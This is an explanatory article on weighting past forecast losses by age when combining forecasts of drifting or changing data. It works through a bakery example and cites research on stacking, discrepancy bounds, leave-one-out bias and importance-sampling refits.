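# Weighting past forecast losses by age when combining forecasts of changing data

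## What is being weighted: forecasters and past losses

Forecast combination means merging several predictions of the same quantity into one. Retailers, electricity companies, economists and epidemiologists all use it. In *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues conclude that combined forecasts are on average substantially more accurate than the individual forecasts. Their history starts with Francis Galton, who in 1906 visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the true weight.

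Galton's guessers each guessed once, and their guesses counted equally. When forecasters predict the same series day after day, whoever combines their forecasts can use their past errors to give the better forecasters more weight. But if the series or the forecasters have changed, an error from five years ago is weak evidence about tomorrow's error. Weighting past losses by age keeps the older errors in use but gives recent ones more influence.

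### The table of past losses

A bakery decides each evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. The owner guesses, a spreadsheet repeats the sales from the same weekday a week earlier, and a statistical model computes a figure from the weather forecast and the last few days' sales. All three are forecasters, meaning any person or procedure that makes a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, allow a forecast to be "entirely judgmental", so long as it relies only on information available one period earlier. K is the number of forecasters, here three, and k is any one of them.

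After each day, every forecast gets a loss, a number that scores it against the outcome, with lower being better. The most familiar loss is squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose the shop sold 52 loaves on day 6. The owner had predicted 49, the spreadsheet 54 and the model 51, so their losses were 9, 4 and 1. Squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately, so an error of three loaves gives nine times the loss of an error of one.

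Put the losses in a table with a row for each period and a column for each forecaster, and six days at the bakery might look like this:

| Day | Owner | Spreadsheet | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The table grows by one row a day. On the evening of day 6, the three forecasters issue their forecasts for day 7, and the baker combines them using weights computed from rows 1 to 6. Once the shop has counted its day 7 sales, the three new losses go into row 7 and the baker recomputes the weights for day 8. The weights for a given day can use only the rows above it. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, treat this loop as the usual setting and study two ways in which practice departs from it. The loss for a forecast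 several periods ahead is known only after those periods have passed, and statistical offices or grid operators sometimes revise the outcome itself months later.

Squared error suits a forecast that is a single number. Many forecasters give probabilities instead, and the standard measure for these is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Say the model gives an 80% chance that the shop will sell out and the owner gives 50%. If the shop sells out, their log scores are log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.5 = −0.69, in natural logarithms. If it doesn't, the model gets log 0.2 = −1.61 and the owner still gets −0.69. A higher log score is better, so flipping its sign gives a loss that fits in the same table.

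For a quantity such as the number of loaves, a probability density takes the place of the probability. Two forecasts with the same centre can then have different log scores. When the outcome is 52, a bell curve centred on 51 scores −1.74 if its standard deviation is 2, but −2.23 if its standard deviation is 0.5, because the narrower forecast was overconfident. The squared error of the centre is 1 in both cases.

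The log score is popular because it is proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano point out that no other proper scoring rule is local. They also note that exponentiating a forecaster's average log score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred.

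### Weights on forecasters and weights on periods

The combination weight w_k is forecaster k's share in the combined forecast. Most commonly, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. With weights of 0.2 for the owner, 0.3 for the spreadsheet and 0.5 for the model, the combined forecast for day 6 is 0.2 × 49 + 0.3 × 54 + 0.5 × 51 = 51.5 loaves. Its squared error is 0.25, lower than that of any single forecaster. By luck, the spreadsheet's forecast was too high and the other two were too low, so the errors partly cancelled. Wang and colleagues warn that forecasts seldom fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

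Averaging probability forecasts in the same way produces a linear pool. If the model has a weight of 0.6 and the owner 0.4, the pooled probability that the shop sells out is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. If the shop does sell out, the pool's log score is log 0.68 = −0.39.

The combination weights depend on how the forecasters' losses compare from period to period as well as on each forecaster's average loss, so a clearly inferior forecaster can still get some weight. *Prediction with Misspecified Models* gives an invented example with two models. The first predicts well most of the time but gives a probability below 0.001 to extreme outcomes that occur about 5% of the time. The second allows for those extremes but is much worse overall, with an expected log score of −307.5 over 100 periods against −269.1 for the first. The best pool gives the second model a weight of 0.092 and scores −230.3,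 close to the −225.3 that the true distribution would score.

Age weights apply to the other dimension of the table. The age weight π_t is the weight on the losses of period t. It is the same for every forecaster, and it never falls as t gets more recent, so that yesterday's loss counts at least as much as last month's. The ordinary way to summarise a forecaster's record over T periods is to add up the losses and divide by T. The age-weighted version replaces that plain average with

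L_k = (π_1 × loss in period 1 + π_2 × loss in period 2 + … + π_T × loss in period T) / (π_1 + π_2 + … + π_T).

Because of the division, only the ratios between the age weights matter. If the weights are all equal, the formula gives the plain average. If they are 0 up to some date and 1 afterwards, it gives the average over a recent window.

At the bakery, the plain averages are 4.00 for the owner, 4.83 for the spreadsheet and 5.83 for the model. Age weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 reverse this order. The owner's average becomes (1×1 + 2×0 + 3×1 + 4×4 + 5×9 + 6×9) / 21 = 5.67, the spreadsheet's 4.71 and the model's 3.81.

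Whether the new order is the better guide to day 7 depends on why the losses changed. Perhaps a tram stop opened outside the shop on day 4 and the owner's long experience of the street stopped being useful. Or perhaps the owner just had two unlucky days, and the age weights give too little weight to good evidence from earlier days, since days 5 and 6 carry 11/21 of the total. All discounting involves this trade-off. Schemes that favour recent errors can follow a changing relationship between forecasters, but Wang and colleagues note that they also make the estimated weights noisier and work quite poorly when the process is stable.

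In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted as a chapter in 2010), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts with weights based on past errors, and some of their proposed rules already counted recent errors more heavily. The explicit form with a non-decreasing sequence π comes from *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021), where Yao, Pirš and colleagues suggest it for time series that may not be stationary. It modifies stacking, which picks the combination weights that would have scored best on past forecasts. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022) instead use π for the weights on forecasters in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*.

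### Drift and breaks

A process is stationary when its probability law does not change over time. Rolls of a die are the standard example, because the results vary but the odds stay the same. All other processes are non-stationary, and they can change gradually, which is called drift, or suddenly, which is called a break. For example, bread sales in a neighbourhood drift upward as young families slowly move in, while the opening of a tram stop causes a break.

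Forecasts are particularly damaged by a break that changes the level to which a series tends to return, which econometricians call a location shift. Kim and colleagues explain that a model fitted before the shift keeps forecasting toward the old level. Its errors are then biased in one direction, and the low losses in its older rows are a misleading guide to its future performance.

The forecasters can also change, even if the thing they forecast does not. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) combines temperature forecasts from several providers, including the French weather service MétéoFrance, to predict electricity demand. Weather forecasting has changed over the years covered by the data, and the early records no longer represent the forecasts that the providers issue now. The study therefore estimated its fixed combination weights on 2021 and 2022 only,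 a shorter period than the one used to train the demand models. In effect, it set the age weight to 0 before 2021 and to 1 from then on.

Economic forecasting supplies a longer record. Geweke and Amisano scored three models of the US economy on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of seven series, including output growth, inflation and the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, from 1966 to the third quarter of 2010. One was a structural model derived from economic theory. Another was a vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them, and the last was a factor model, which condenses many series into a few common movements. Their average log scores, where higher is better, were:

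| Period | Structural model | Vector autoregression | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1984 | −7.36 | −8.02 | −7.12 |
| 1985–2007 | −4.76 | −4.48 | −4.81 |
| 2008–2010 | −8.92 | −8.95 | −9.06 |
| Whole span | −6.19 | −6.29 | −6.11 |

A different forecaster did best in each of the three periods. The vector autoregression had the best average for the 23 years from 1985, but it did so badly before then that it ranks last on the plain average over the whole span. Anyone relying on that average would have undervalued it for a long time. The last period is weaker evidence, with only eleven quarters and a gap of 0.03 between the top two. A pool with equal shares scored −5.80 over the whole span, almost the same as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight, so changes in which forecaster is best do not always lead to large gains from reweighting.

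### Discounting losses, data or forecasts

People who forecast for a living discount old things for several different purposes, and the shared vocabulary makes them easy to mix up.

Age weights on losses apply to the track records of finished forecasts. Dynamic model averaging, a widely used method from 2010, works this way. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes it as using a forgetting factor to discount past evidence so that the combination weights track recent performance. This changes the models' shares of the combination but not the models themselves.

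A single model can also discount the observations it learns from. Bernaciak and Griffin discount both observations and losses in one study of exchange rates. One of their forecasters is a random walk, a model in which the best guess for next month's rate is this month's. To estimate how widely the rate might swing, they take a moving average of past movements in which each month counts 0.97 times as much as the month after it. This discounts the data within one forecaster. They then weight that forecaster and up to 2,047 others by discounted past scores, which discounts the losses. They use the terms discount factor, forgetting factor and decay factor interchangeably, so readers have to check what the factor multiplies.

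Forecasters can discard old data even when the weights that combine them don't discount old losses. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano fitted six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, each using only the latest 1,250 trading days, or about five years. When choosing the pool's weights, however, they counted every day's log score equally, whether it dated from 1976 or 2005. This can be reasonable, because if every forecaster adapts to change on its own, their relative performance may hold steady even while the data shift.

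Forecasting platforms instead favour newer forecasts of a single event. On Metaculus, a site where members of the public put probabilities on future events, the community prediction is a median that uses only each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to the more recent ones. For example, the question of whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019 opened in May 2017 and resolved in February 2019. Nobody had a loss on the question until it resolved, but newer forecasts deserved more weight because the people making them had read more news.

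Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) use that question as their running example in *Kairosis*. They report two established options, which are to weight forecasts by an exponential decay in their age or to keep only the most recent 20%. Their own method estimates when the spread of forecasts last changed sharply, and weights each forecast by the probability that it came after that change. It uses only the forecasts, not the forecasters' past accuracy. They note that weights for skill could be added, and those would have to come from the forecasters' losses on earlier questions.

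## What must stay stable for past losses to predict the next one

On the evening of day 6, the baker wants to know how large each forecaster's loss will be on day 7. The loss depends on how many customers come in, so the baker can at best estimate the expected loss, the average over everything that might happen on day 7 given what has happened so far. Suppose day 7's sales have a mean of 52 loaves and a variance of 4. If the owner forecasts 49, the expected squared error is (49 − 52)² + 4 = 13. If the model forecasts 51, it is (51 − 52)² + 4 = 5. The baker doesn't know the mean or the variance and can only estimate the expected losses from the table of past losses.

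Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, define the same target more generally as the expected loss in period T+1 conditional on the record up to period T. They contrast it with a coarser target, the expected loss averaged over all the records that could have occurred. The baker needs weights for this street after this particular week, so the conditional target is the relevant one, though it is harder to estimate because the week happened only once.

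### The classical case for using history

Geweke and Amisano assume that the series is ergodic, which means that one long record is enough to learn its probabilities. For example, the share of rainy days approaches the probability of rain as the record grows, whichever record chance produces. Under this assumption, each forecaster's average log score converges to a fixed limit, and so do the combination weights that maximize the pool's past score. Every period is then equally good evidence about that limit, so discounting older periods loses information.

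Showing that the weights converge requires ergodicity, but computing them does not. In Geweke and Amisano's study of S&P 500 returns, weights updated daily scored almost the same as the best fixed weights chosen using the full sample. This would be expected if the forecasters' relative performance had been roughly stable.

Yao and colleagues similarly write that, "assuming some stationary condition", the average of past one-step-ahead log scores approximates the expected log score of the next outcome. They don't say what the condition is.

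Suppose the baker flips a coin to choose between two towns and then stays in the chosen one for good. Viewed from before the flip, the sales process is stationary but not ergodic, because even a long sales record would cover only one town. This is harmless, since tomorrow's customers will come from the same town as yesterday's. A change in the probability law of the process does more damage. If a forecaster's expected loss is 1 for 900 days and 4 from then on, the plain average of past losses is still only 1.3 after 100 days at the new level, and 2.5 after 900 days.

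Even if the process is ergodic, the long-run average loss may not predict tomorrow's loss well. Suppose the owner's expected loss is 9 on wet days and 1 on dry days, and a third of days are wet. The owner's average loss converges to 3.67, but if the baker knows tomorrow's weather, the expected loss is either 9 or 1. The long-run average is a sensible basis for weights that will stay in place for months, but a poor one for tomorrow's weights if the forecasters' relative accuracy depends on something the baker can observe tonight.

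### Bias and noise in an age-weighted average

Write μ_t for a forecaster's expected loss in period t, and q_t for the age weights scaled to sum to one. The actual loss in period t is μ_t plus a random surprise. Suppose for now that the surprises are independent, with mean zero and the same variance σ². Because the q_t sum to one, subtracting the target μ_{T+1} from the weighted average leaves

Σ q_t × loss_t − μ_{T+1} = Σ q_t (μ_t − μ_{T+1}) + Σ q_t × surprise_t.

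The sum containing the μ's is the bias. It is zero if the expected loss has never changed, and it grows with the weight on periods when the expected loss was different from what it will be next. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so an expected loss that wobbles around a constant level causes little bias. The sum of surprises is noise, with mean zero and variance σ²Σq_t². The mean squared error of the estimate is therefore

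(Σ q_t (μ_t − μ_{T+1}))² + σ² Σ q_t².

A plain average of n independent losses has noise variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the weighted average's variance, σ²Σq_t², gives n = 1/Σq_t², or (Σπ_t)²/Σπ_t² in terms of the unscaled age weights. This n is the effective number of losses, meaning the number of equally weighted independent losses that would give an equally precise average. The bakery's age weights of 1 to 6 give 21²/91 = 4.85, so favoring recent days loses as much precision as dropping a little over one of the six days from a plain average. In a long record where each loss counts 0.97 times as much as the one after it, the effective number is about 66, however many years of data the forecaster has stored.

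Weighting by age helps if the expected loss changes fast enough relative to the noise. Suppose the owner's expected loss rises by d every day. The weighted average of past losses then has a bias of −d times their weighted mean age, where yesterday's loss is one day old. Over six days, the mean age is 3.5 days with equal weights and 2.67 days with weights rising from 1 for the oldest loss to 6 for the newest. The age weights reduce the squared bias by 5.14d² and raise the noise variance by 0.040σ², so they give a lower mean squared error if d is more than about 9% of σ. A daily drift that small would be impossible to detect from six days of losses.

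Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, prove a version of the split for averages over a recent window. With high probability, the error is at most the largest difference between the current expected loss and any other in the window, plus a noise term roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of losses. If the expected loss moves by at most Δ per period and there is one loss per period, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the resulting error to Δ^(1/3). So if the drift is an eighth as fast, the best window is four times as long and the error is half as large.

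How much to favour recent losses also depends on the number of losses per period. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, uses weights q_t on past validation scores to choose between models, and bounds how much worse the chosen model can be than the best one. The bound contains the drift averaged under these weights and a noise term multiplied by √Σq_t², which is smallest for equal weights. Putting all the weight on the latest of 100 scores makes the noise term ten times as large as equal weights would. More observations per period reduce the noise but not the drift terms, so the bound favours recent scores most when each period has many observations.

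Fifty years of US earnings data fit this pattern. The best single predictor of pay changed once, from sex to education in 1983, and equal weighting was slow to reflect the change. Using only the latest score was the worst policy in small samples and the best in large ones. A retailer who forecasts thousands of products a day can discount old losses much faster than the baker, who has one loss a day, although the retailer's losses are not all independent when products share weather and holidays.

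Losses are often not independent. For example, a heat wave can spoil a week of forecasts, making the losses of neighbouring days similar. If the age weights change slowly, the formula still gives approximately the right noise variance when σ² is replaced by the long-run variance, which is σ² plus twice the sum of the covariances between losses one period apart, two periods apart and so on. If each loss has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that and so on, the long-run variance is three times σ², and an average of 60 losses is about as noisy as an average of 20 independent ones.

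Autocorrelation also favours discounting, because when losses come in runs, yesterday's loss carries information about tomorrow's that a loss from last year doesn't. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, calculate this effect for forecasts that are weighted averages of a series' own past values, and the same calculation applies when the series consists of losses. On a stationary series in which each value depends on the one before with a coefficient above 1/3, exponentially decaying weights can beat the plain average. In their simulations with a coefficient of 0.7, exponential weights reduced the mean squared error by 33% relative to the plain average, while a rolling window brought no improvement. A gain from discounting past losses therefore doesn't prove that anything has changed.

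### A guarantee that does not assume stationarity

Autocorrelation causes difficulty when each surprise is measured against a fixed average. Kuznetsov and Mohri instead measure it against the expected loss given the record through the previous period. If a heat wave has started, the expected loss for the next day is higher, and only the difference between the actual and expected loss counts as a surprise. By construction, that difference has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so surprises from different periods are uncorrelated no matter how strongly the series depends on its past.

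For this reason their theorem needs no mixing assumption. Mixing means that events far apart in time become nearly independent, and many earlier guarantees for dependent data rely on it. Kuznetsov and Mohri object that mixing is hard to verify in practice, that it can fail even for some simple autoregressive processes, and that its definition does not involve the loss or the forecasters. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) lists several results for drifting data that require independent observations and others that require mixing, and describes Kuznetsov and Mohri's work as placing no restriction on dependence.

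The dependence has to go somewhere, and it goes into a quantity they call the discrepancy. For a set of forecasters and weights q,

disc(q) = the largest value, over all forecasters, of [expected loss in period T+1 given the record up to T] − Σ q_t × [expected loss in period t given the record up to t−1].

This is the bias from the previous derivation with its sign flipped, for the forecaster whose weighted past expected loss most understates its expected loss in the next period. If disc(q) is 3, some forecaster's weighted past expected loss is 3 lower than its expected loss in the next period. If the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and the weights sum to one, disc(q) is zero for any fixed set of forecasting rules.

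The theorem then bounds the next loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every forecaster in the set satisfies

expected next loss ≤ Σ q_t × loss_t + disc(q) + 2α + M √(Σq_t²) √(2 log(N/δ)).

The baker can read only one of these terms off the table, the weighted average of past losses. M is an upper limit on the loss, so the result covers squared error only if the errors are bounded, and the log score only if the probabilities forecasters give to what happens stay above some positive minimum. The factor √(Σq_t²) is one over the square root of the effective number of losses. N counts the different patterns of loss the forecasters could produce, treating patterns within α of each other as the same. The bound includes N because it has to hold for all the forecasters at once, including whichever one happened to be lucky. The forecasting rules may use the entire history, so a model that re-estimates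 its parameters every night counts as a single rule.

For a fixed list of K forecasters, N is at most K, and α can shrink to zero. Suppose the errors of the bakery's three forecasters never exceed 5 loaves, so that M is 25, and we allow a 5% chance that the bound fails. With an effective number of 100 losses, the last term is 25 × √(2 log 60) / 10 = 7.2, which is larger than any of the three forecasters' average losses. Reducing it to 1 would take about 5,100 effective losses, or 14 years of daily baking. Because the bound holds for every bounded process, it is loose for any particular one. It is useful for showing which quantities matter, and that a bounded process needs to meet no condition other than a small disc(q).

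Nobody can compute disc(q) from the record, because it includes the expected loss of a period that hasn't happened. Kuznetsov and Mohri say that estimating it requires a further assumption. They assume that, on average, the process does not change drastically from one period to the next, so the last s periods can stand in for the next one. The discrepancy then splits into the difference between the weighted record and the last s periods, which the data can estimate, and the difference between the last s periods and period T+1, which they assume is small.

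In the bakery example, the last two days stand in for day 7. Their average losses are 9 for the owner, 4 for the spreadsheet and 1 for the model. Equal weights on all six days gave the owner an average loss of 4.00, so the estimated discrepancy is 9 − 4 = 5. The age weights of 1 to 6 gave the owner 5.67, which reduces the estimated discrepancy to 3.33. Equal weights on only the last two days would reduce it to zero, but only because the same two noisy losses are also the estimate for day 7. The theorem for the estimated discrepancy therefore adds another noise term, which grows as q moves away from equal weights on the last s periods.

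The part they assume to be small is at most (s+1)/2 × M × γ, where γ is the largest change in the conditional probability law between neighbouring periods. With s = 10 and γ = 0.01, that is 5.5% of M. If a tram stop opens on the morning of day 7, γ is large and past losses contain no sign of the change. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite Barve and Long's result that any method for classifying independent observations from a drifting source has an error at least of order γ^(1/3). The window calculation of Han and colleagues has the same cube root.

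### Stable data, stable losses and stable loss gaps

Combination weights depend on how the forecasters compare, so the differences between their losses in the same period, the loss gaps, must persist. The data can change a great deal without changing the gaps. In the example for day 7, the owner's expected loss was 13 and the model's was 5. If a street festival raised the variance of sales from 4 to 40, the expected losses would be 49 and 41, and the gap would still be 8.

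Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, analyse this case for linear regression. Their results also apply to combination weights chosen by minimizing squared error, since choosing them this way means regressing the outcome on the forecasts. They let the variance of the noise in the outcome grow steadily from 0.12 to 2.72 by period 200 and keep everything else constant. The growing noise adds the same amount to every predictor's expected loss, so the best predictor stays the same and old data cause no bias. Yet the usual measures of discrepancy keep rising, because they compare the level of the losses in different periods. A forecaster who picked age weights to keep such a measure small would discard useful data.

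Applying the bias and noise split to the gaps between the models' losses avoids the problem. Han and colleagues show that when someone chooses between two models, the expected extra loss from choosing the worse one is at most the error in the estimated gap. The bias then depends only on how the gap has changed. The noise depends on the gap's variance, which tends to be lower than the variance of either loss when the two models make similar errors.

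Losses from noisier periods are still less reliable for comparing forecasts. With squared error, the standard deviation of the gap between two forecasts' losses is twice the distance between the forecasts times the standard deviation of the outcome. For forecasts of 49 and 51, raising the variance of sales from 4 to 40 doesn't change the expected gap but increases its standard deviation from 8 to about 25.

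This cancellation happens with squared error but not with the log score. Suppose two forecasters both centre their bell curves correctly, but one uses a standard deviation of 1 and the other uses 2. The narrower forecast has the better expected log score when the variance of the outcome is below about 1.85; above that, the wider one does better. If volatility rises past that point, their ranking on the log score reverses, while the gap between their squared errors stays at zero. Log-score gaps between probability forecasts of share returns or electricity prices are therefore likely to change with volatility.

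The models of the US economy in the previous section had both kinds of movement. From 1966–1984 to 1985–2007, the structural model's average log score rose by 2.60 and the vector autoregression's rose by 3.54. Most of the improvement was common to both, but the gap between them changed by 0.94, enough to reverse their order. In *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) show that changes in the mean loss gap over time affect the Diebold–Mariano test, the standard way to check whether two forecasters are equally accurate.

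Losses can also drift when the data-generating process is stable, because forecasting models learn, and a model with many parameters needs longer to learn them. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call the result the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits (units of base-2 log loss). After that the richer model predicted better, but its total loss stayed higher until about character 310,000.

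Standard Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their total log loss over the whole record, kept favoring the simpler model during those 210,000 characters, even though the richer model's loss there was about 0.19 bits per character lower. Weighting old and new losses equally preserved the lead the simpler model had built up while the richer one was still learning. This could have happened without any change in Wilde's prose, and van Erven and colleagues argue that the pattern is widespread in theory and in real data.

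Learning effects are largest when models start with little data and train on all of it as it accumulates. A rolling training window, like the one Geweke and Amisano used for their S&P 500 models, removes these effects. A model that always trains on the same amount of data has a constant expected loss on a stationary series, so any lasting drift in the differences between the models' losses would have to come from changes in the market.

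### When the relevant past is not the recent past

In the cases so far, older losses were never more relevant than newer ones, but Kuznetsov and Mohri give an example in which age is the wrong criterion. A process moves around a circle of N states. From state i, it steps down one state with probability p_i and up one with probability 1 − p_i. Each forecaster predicts a weighted average of the two neighbouring states. If p_i is the same for every state, each forecaster's expected loss is the same in every period, and disc(q) is zero for any weights that sum to one, even if the process starts out of equilibrium and so isn't stationary.

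If p_i differs from state to state, equal weights generally give a discrepancy above zero, because they mix losses from states where the forecasters do well with losses from states where they do badly. Putting weight only on periods that began in the current state brings the discrepancy back to zero. Weighting those periods equally gives the largest effective number of losses. With 200 periods and a circle of ten states, that might be about 20 losses scattered over the whole record.

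Non-decreasing age weights can't give weight only to the periods that match the present state, unless those periods are the most recent ones. If period 37 matches and gets some weight, then periods 38 to 200 must each get at least as much. The bakery has the same problem every Friday evening. If there is a market on Saturdays and the owner is good at judging market crowds, last Saturday's loss is more useful than Thursday's, but age weights give Thursday's at least as much weight.

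Giraitis and colleagues object that if monetary policy regimes come and go, data from an earlier spell of the current regime may be more relevant than recent data from a different one. Baranovski describes recurring drift as a cycle in which the next period can resemble an old period at the same point in the cycle more than it resembles last month.

How much this matters depends on how long a regime lasts. If the process stays in one state for much longer than the effective number of losses, most of the weight falls on periods in the present state, and age is an adequate substitute for state. Age weights work less well when regimes change quickly. In Baranovski's sixteen years of US flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons and soon changed back. Choosing by the latest validation score meant reacting to changes that were about to reverse, and with 250 or more flights per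 month, equal weights did best. A moderate decay, fixed in advance, was never the worst of the three policies on either the flight data or the earnings data.

Equal weights do well, though they don't favor the right season either, because the seasonal biases partly cancel in the average and the noise is at its lowest. To do better, the forecaster has to know which state the process is in. That is easy for weekdays and holidays. To forecast a Saturday, the baker can apply age weights to Saturday losses alone, but that leaves only a seventh as many losses. The hierarchical stacking of Yao and colleagues reduces this problem by letting the combination weights differ between observed conditions while pulling them toward a common average, most strongly where a condition has few observations.

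Hidden regimes are harder because the forecaster has to infer the current state from the same losses that are being weighted. Giraitis and colleagues also estimate weights without assuming a shape, so the weights need not decrease with age. This flexibility makes the estimates less precise, because the forecaster must estimate a whole sequence of weights from the record, while a monotone scheme can need only a single rate of decay.

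## Recording one-step-ahead losses without using later data

The bias and noise formulas assume that each loss in the table comes from a forecast that someone could have issued at the time. The bakery owner's forecast for day 6 meets this condition because the owner wrote down 49 loaves the evening before. The statistical model's forecasts may not meet it. If the baker bought the model this morning and ran it over last week's sales, its losses for days 1 to 6 depend on which data the baker used to train it.

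### Fit, forecast, score, store

To fill row t, the modeller estimates the model on periods 1 to t−1, forecasts period t, and records the loss once the outcome is known. The modeller then adds period t to the training data and repeats the process for period t+1. The same cut-off applies to any settings tuned by trial and error, including the rate at which the age weights decay. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, forecast UK inflation partly from individual shop prices and tune their models with a real-time procedure.

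Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, traces this way of evaluating models to the prequential principle, which the statistician A. P. Dawid put forward in 1984. The word blends "predictive" and "sequential". The idea is to judge a model by the series of forecasts it makes, each from the data that came before. For a Bayesian model, this means splitting the probability of the whole series into one-step-ahead pieces:

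p(y_1, …, y_N) = p(y_1) × p(y_2 | y_1) × … × p(y_N | y_1, …, y_{N−1}).

The logarithms of the pieces are the model's one-step-ahead log scores. Their sum from the first period on is the log marginal likelihood, which standard Bayesian model averaging uses to weight models (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019, *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*).

The earliest rows can distort that sum. In Yao's example, the data are scattered closely around zero and a model learns their mean, starting from a prior (its distribution for the mean before any data arrive) with a standard deviation of 10. Widening the prior to 100 or 1,000 divides the marginal likelihood by roughly 10 or 100. Almost all of this drop comes from row 1, where the log score falls by about 2.3 for each tenfold widening. After one observation, the three versions make nearly the same forecasts.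 Bürkner and colleagues therefore start scoring only after a minimum number of observations, 20 for a 98-year record and 100 for a much longer one.

### Why leave-one-out losses are too low

Stacking normally uses leave-one-out cross-validation. The modeller removes one observation, fits the model to all the others, scores its prediction of the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. This works well when the observations have no order, but in a time series it means predicting Wednesday's sales partly from Thursday's.

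Suppose a shop's daily sales follow a random walk with step variance 1. The best forecast from past sales alone is yesterday's figure, which has an expected squared error of 1. A leave-one-out prediction can use the days on both sides, and their midpoint has an expected squared error of only 0.5. If the owner, who talks to the customers, achieves 0.8 with forecasts made the evening before, the owner's forecasts should get more weight than the model's, but ranking by leave-one-out error would put the model first.

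The error also varies with age. The latest day has no later neighbour, so the model's expected loss in that row is the correct 1, while in almost every older row it is 0.5. With age weights, the model would seem to have suddenly got worse. Moderate discounting wouldn't correct the ranking, because most of the weight would still fall on rows with the false 0.5.

Bürkner and colleagues simulated six kinds of series, with and without trends and autocorrelation, and fitted the correct type of model to each. Leave-one-out overstated one-step-ahead accuracy for every kind except the one with a constant mean and no autocorrelation, and it did so most for series with a trend. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, still allows leave-one-out for time series to assess the part of the model that doesn't depend on time.

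### Reweighting an old fit instead of refitting

Refitting a simple regression every period takes almost no time. Bayesian models are often much slower to refit, because fitting one usually means drawing thousands of parameter values from the posterior, the distribution of plausible values given the data. Bürkner and colleagues avoid most of the refits by using importance sampling.

They fit the model once to the first stretch of data and keep the draws. When a new observation arrives, they multiply each draw's weight by the probability density that the draw gave the observation. The next forecast is the weighted average of the draws' forecasts. Suppose one draw puts a bakery's mean sales at 50 loaves and another at 54, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the bakery sells 53, the second draw's density is 2.7 times the first's, so its weight relative to the first's rises by a factor of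 2.7. The draws stay the same, but with their new weights they approximate the posterior that a refit would have produced.

After enough new observations, a few draws have most of the weight and the approximation becomes unreliable. To detect this, the method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tails of distributions, to the largest weights. It then replaces those weights with values from the fitted curve, which makes the average more stable. The curve's shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have finite variance when k is below 0.5, and the approximation remains reliable until k reaches about 0.7. When k exceeds 0.7, the modeller refits the model to all the data so far and starts reweighting from there.

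Bürkner and colleagues tested the method on the yearly water level of Lake Huron and on the date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto, a record that goes back to the ninth century. The sums of one-step-ahead log scores, where higher is better, were:

| Series | Refit every year | Reweighting | Leave-one-out | Refits with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Huron | −93.48 | −93.62 | −88.9 | 3 in 78 forecasts |
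| Cherry blossom | −2345.7 | −2344.9 | −2340.3 | 6 in 727 forecasts |

Reweighting missed the exact totals by 0.1 and 0.8, while leave-one-out missed them by 4.6 and 5.4. In the simulations, no more than 3% of observations needed a refit, and the method cut computing time by a factor of roughly 25 to 100. Those simulations always fitted the type of model that had generated the data. Refits are probably more frequent after a break, since the new observations will have low probability under most of the old draws.

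A total can be accurate even when single rows have errors. This matters more with age weights, which may put most of the weight on a few recent rows. The scores for single rows were accurate on both series for one-step-ahead forecasts, but some of the Lake Huron scores were considerably off for forecasts of four years at a time.

Yao describes running the procedure backward, from a fit to the full data to earlier periods. Bürkner and colleagues also tried this. At the 0.7 threshold, it needed refits at up to 9% of observations, compared with 2% when moving forward, and was no more accurate. A posterior based on more data is narrower, so it supplies few draws in regions that the earlier, wider posterior covers.

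Versions of the forward method are available in R through *lfo_cv.mvgam*, documented by Clark, and the package dynamite. According to the dynamite manual, published by rOpenSci, the standard error the package reports for the total score is a crude approximation because it ignores serial correlation. That standard error would be too small for the autocorrelated losses of the previous section.

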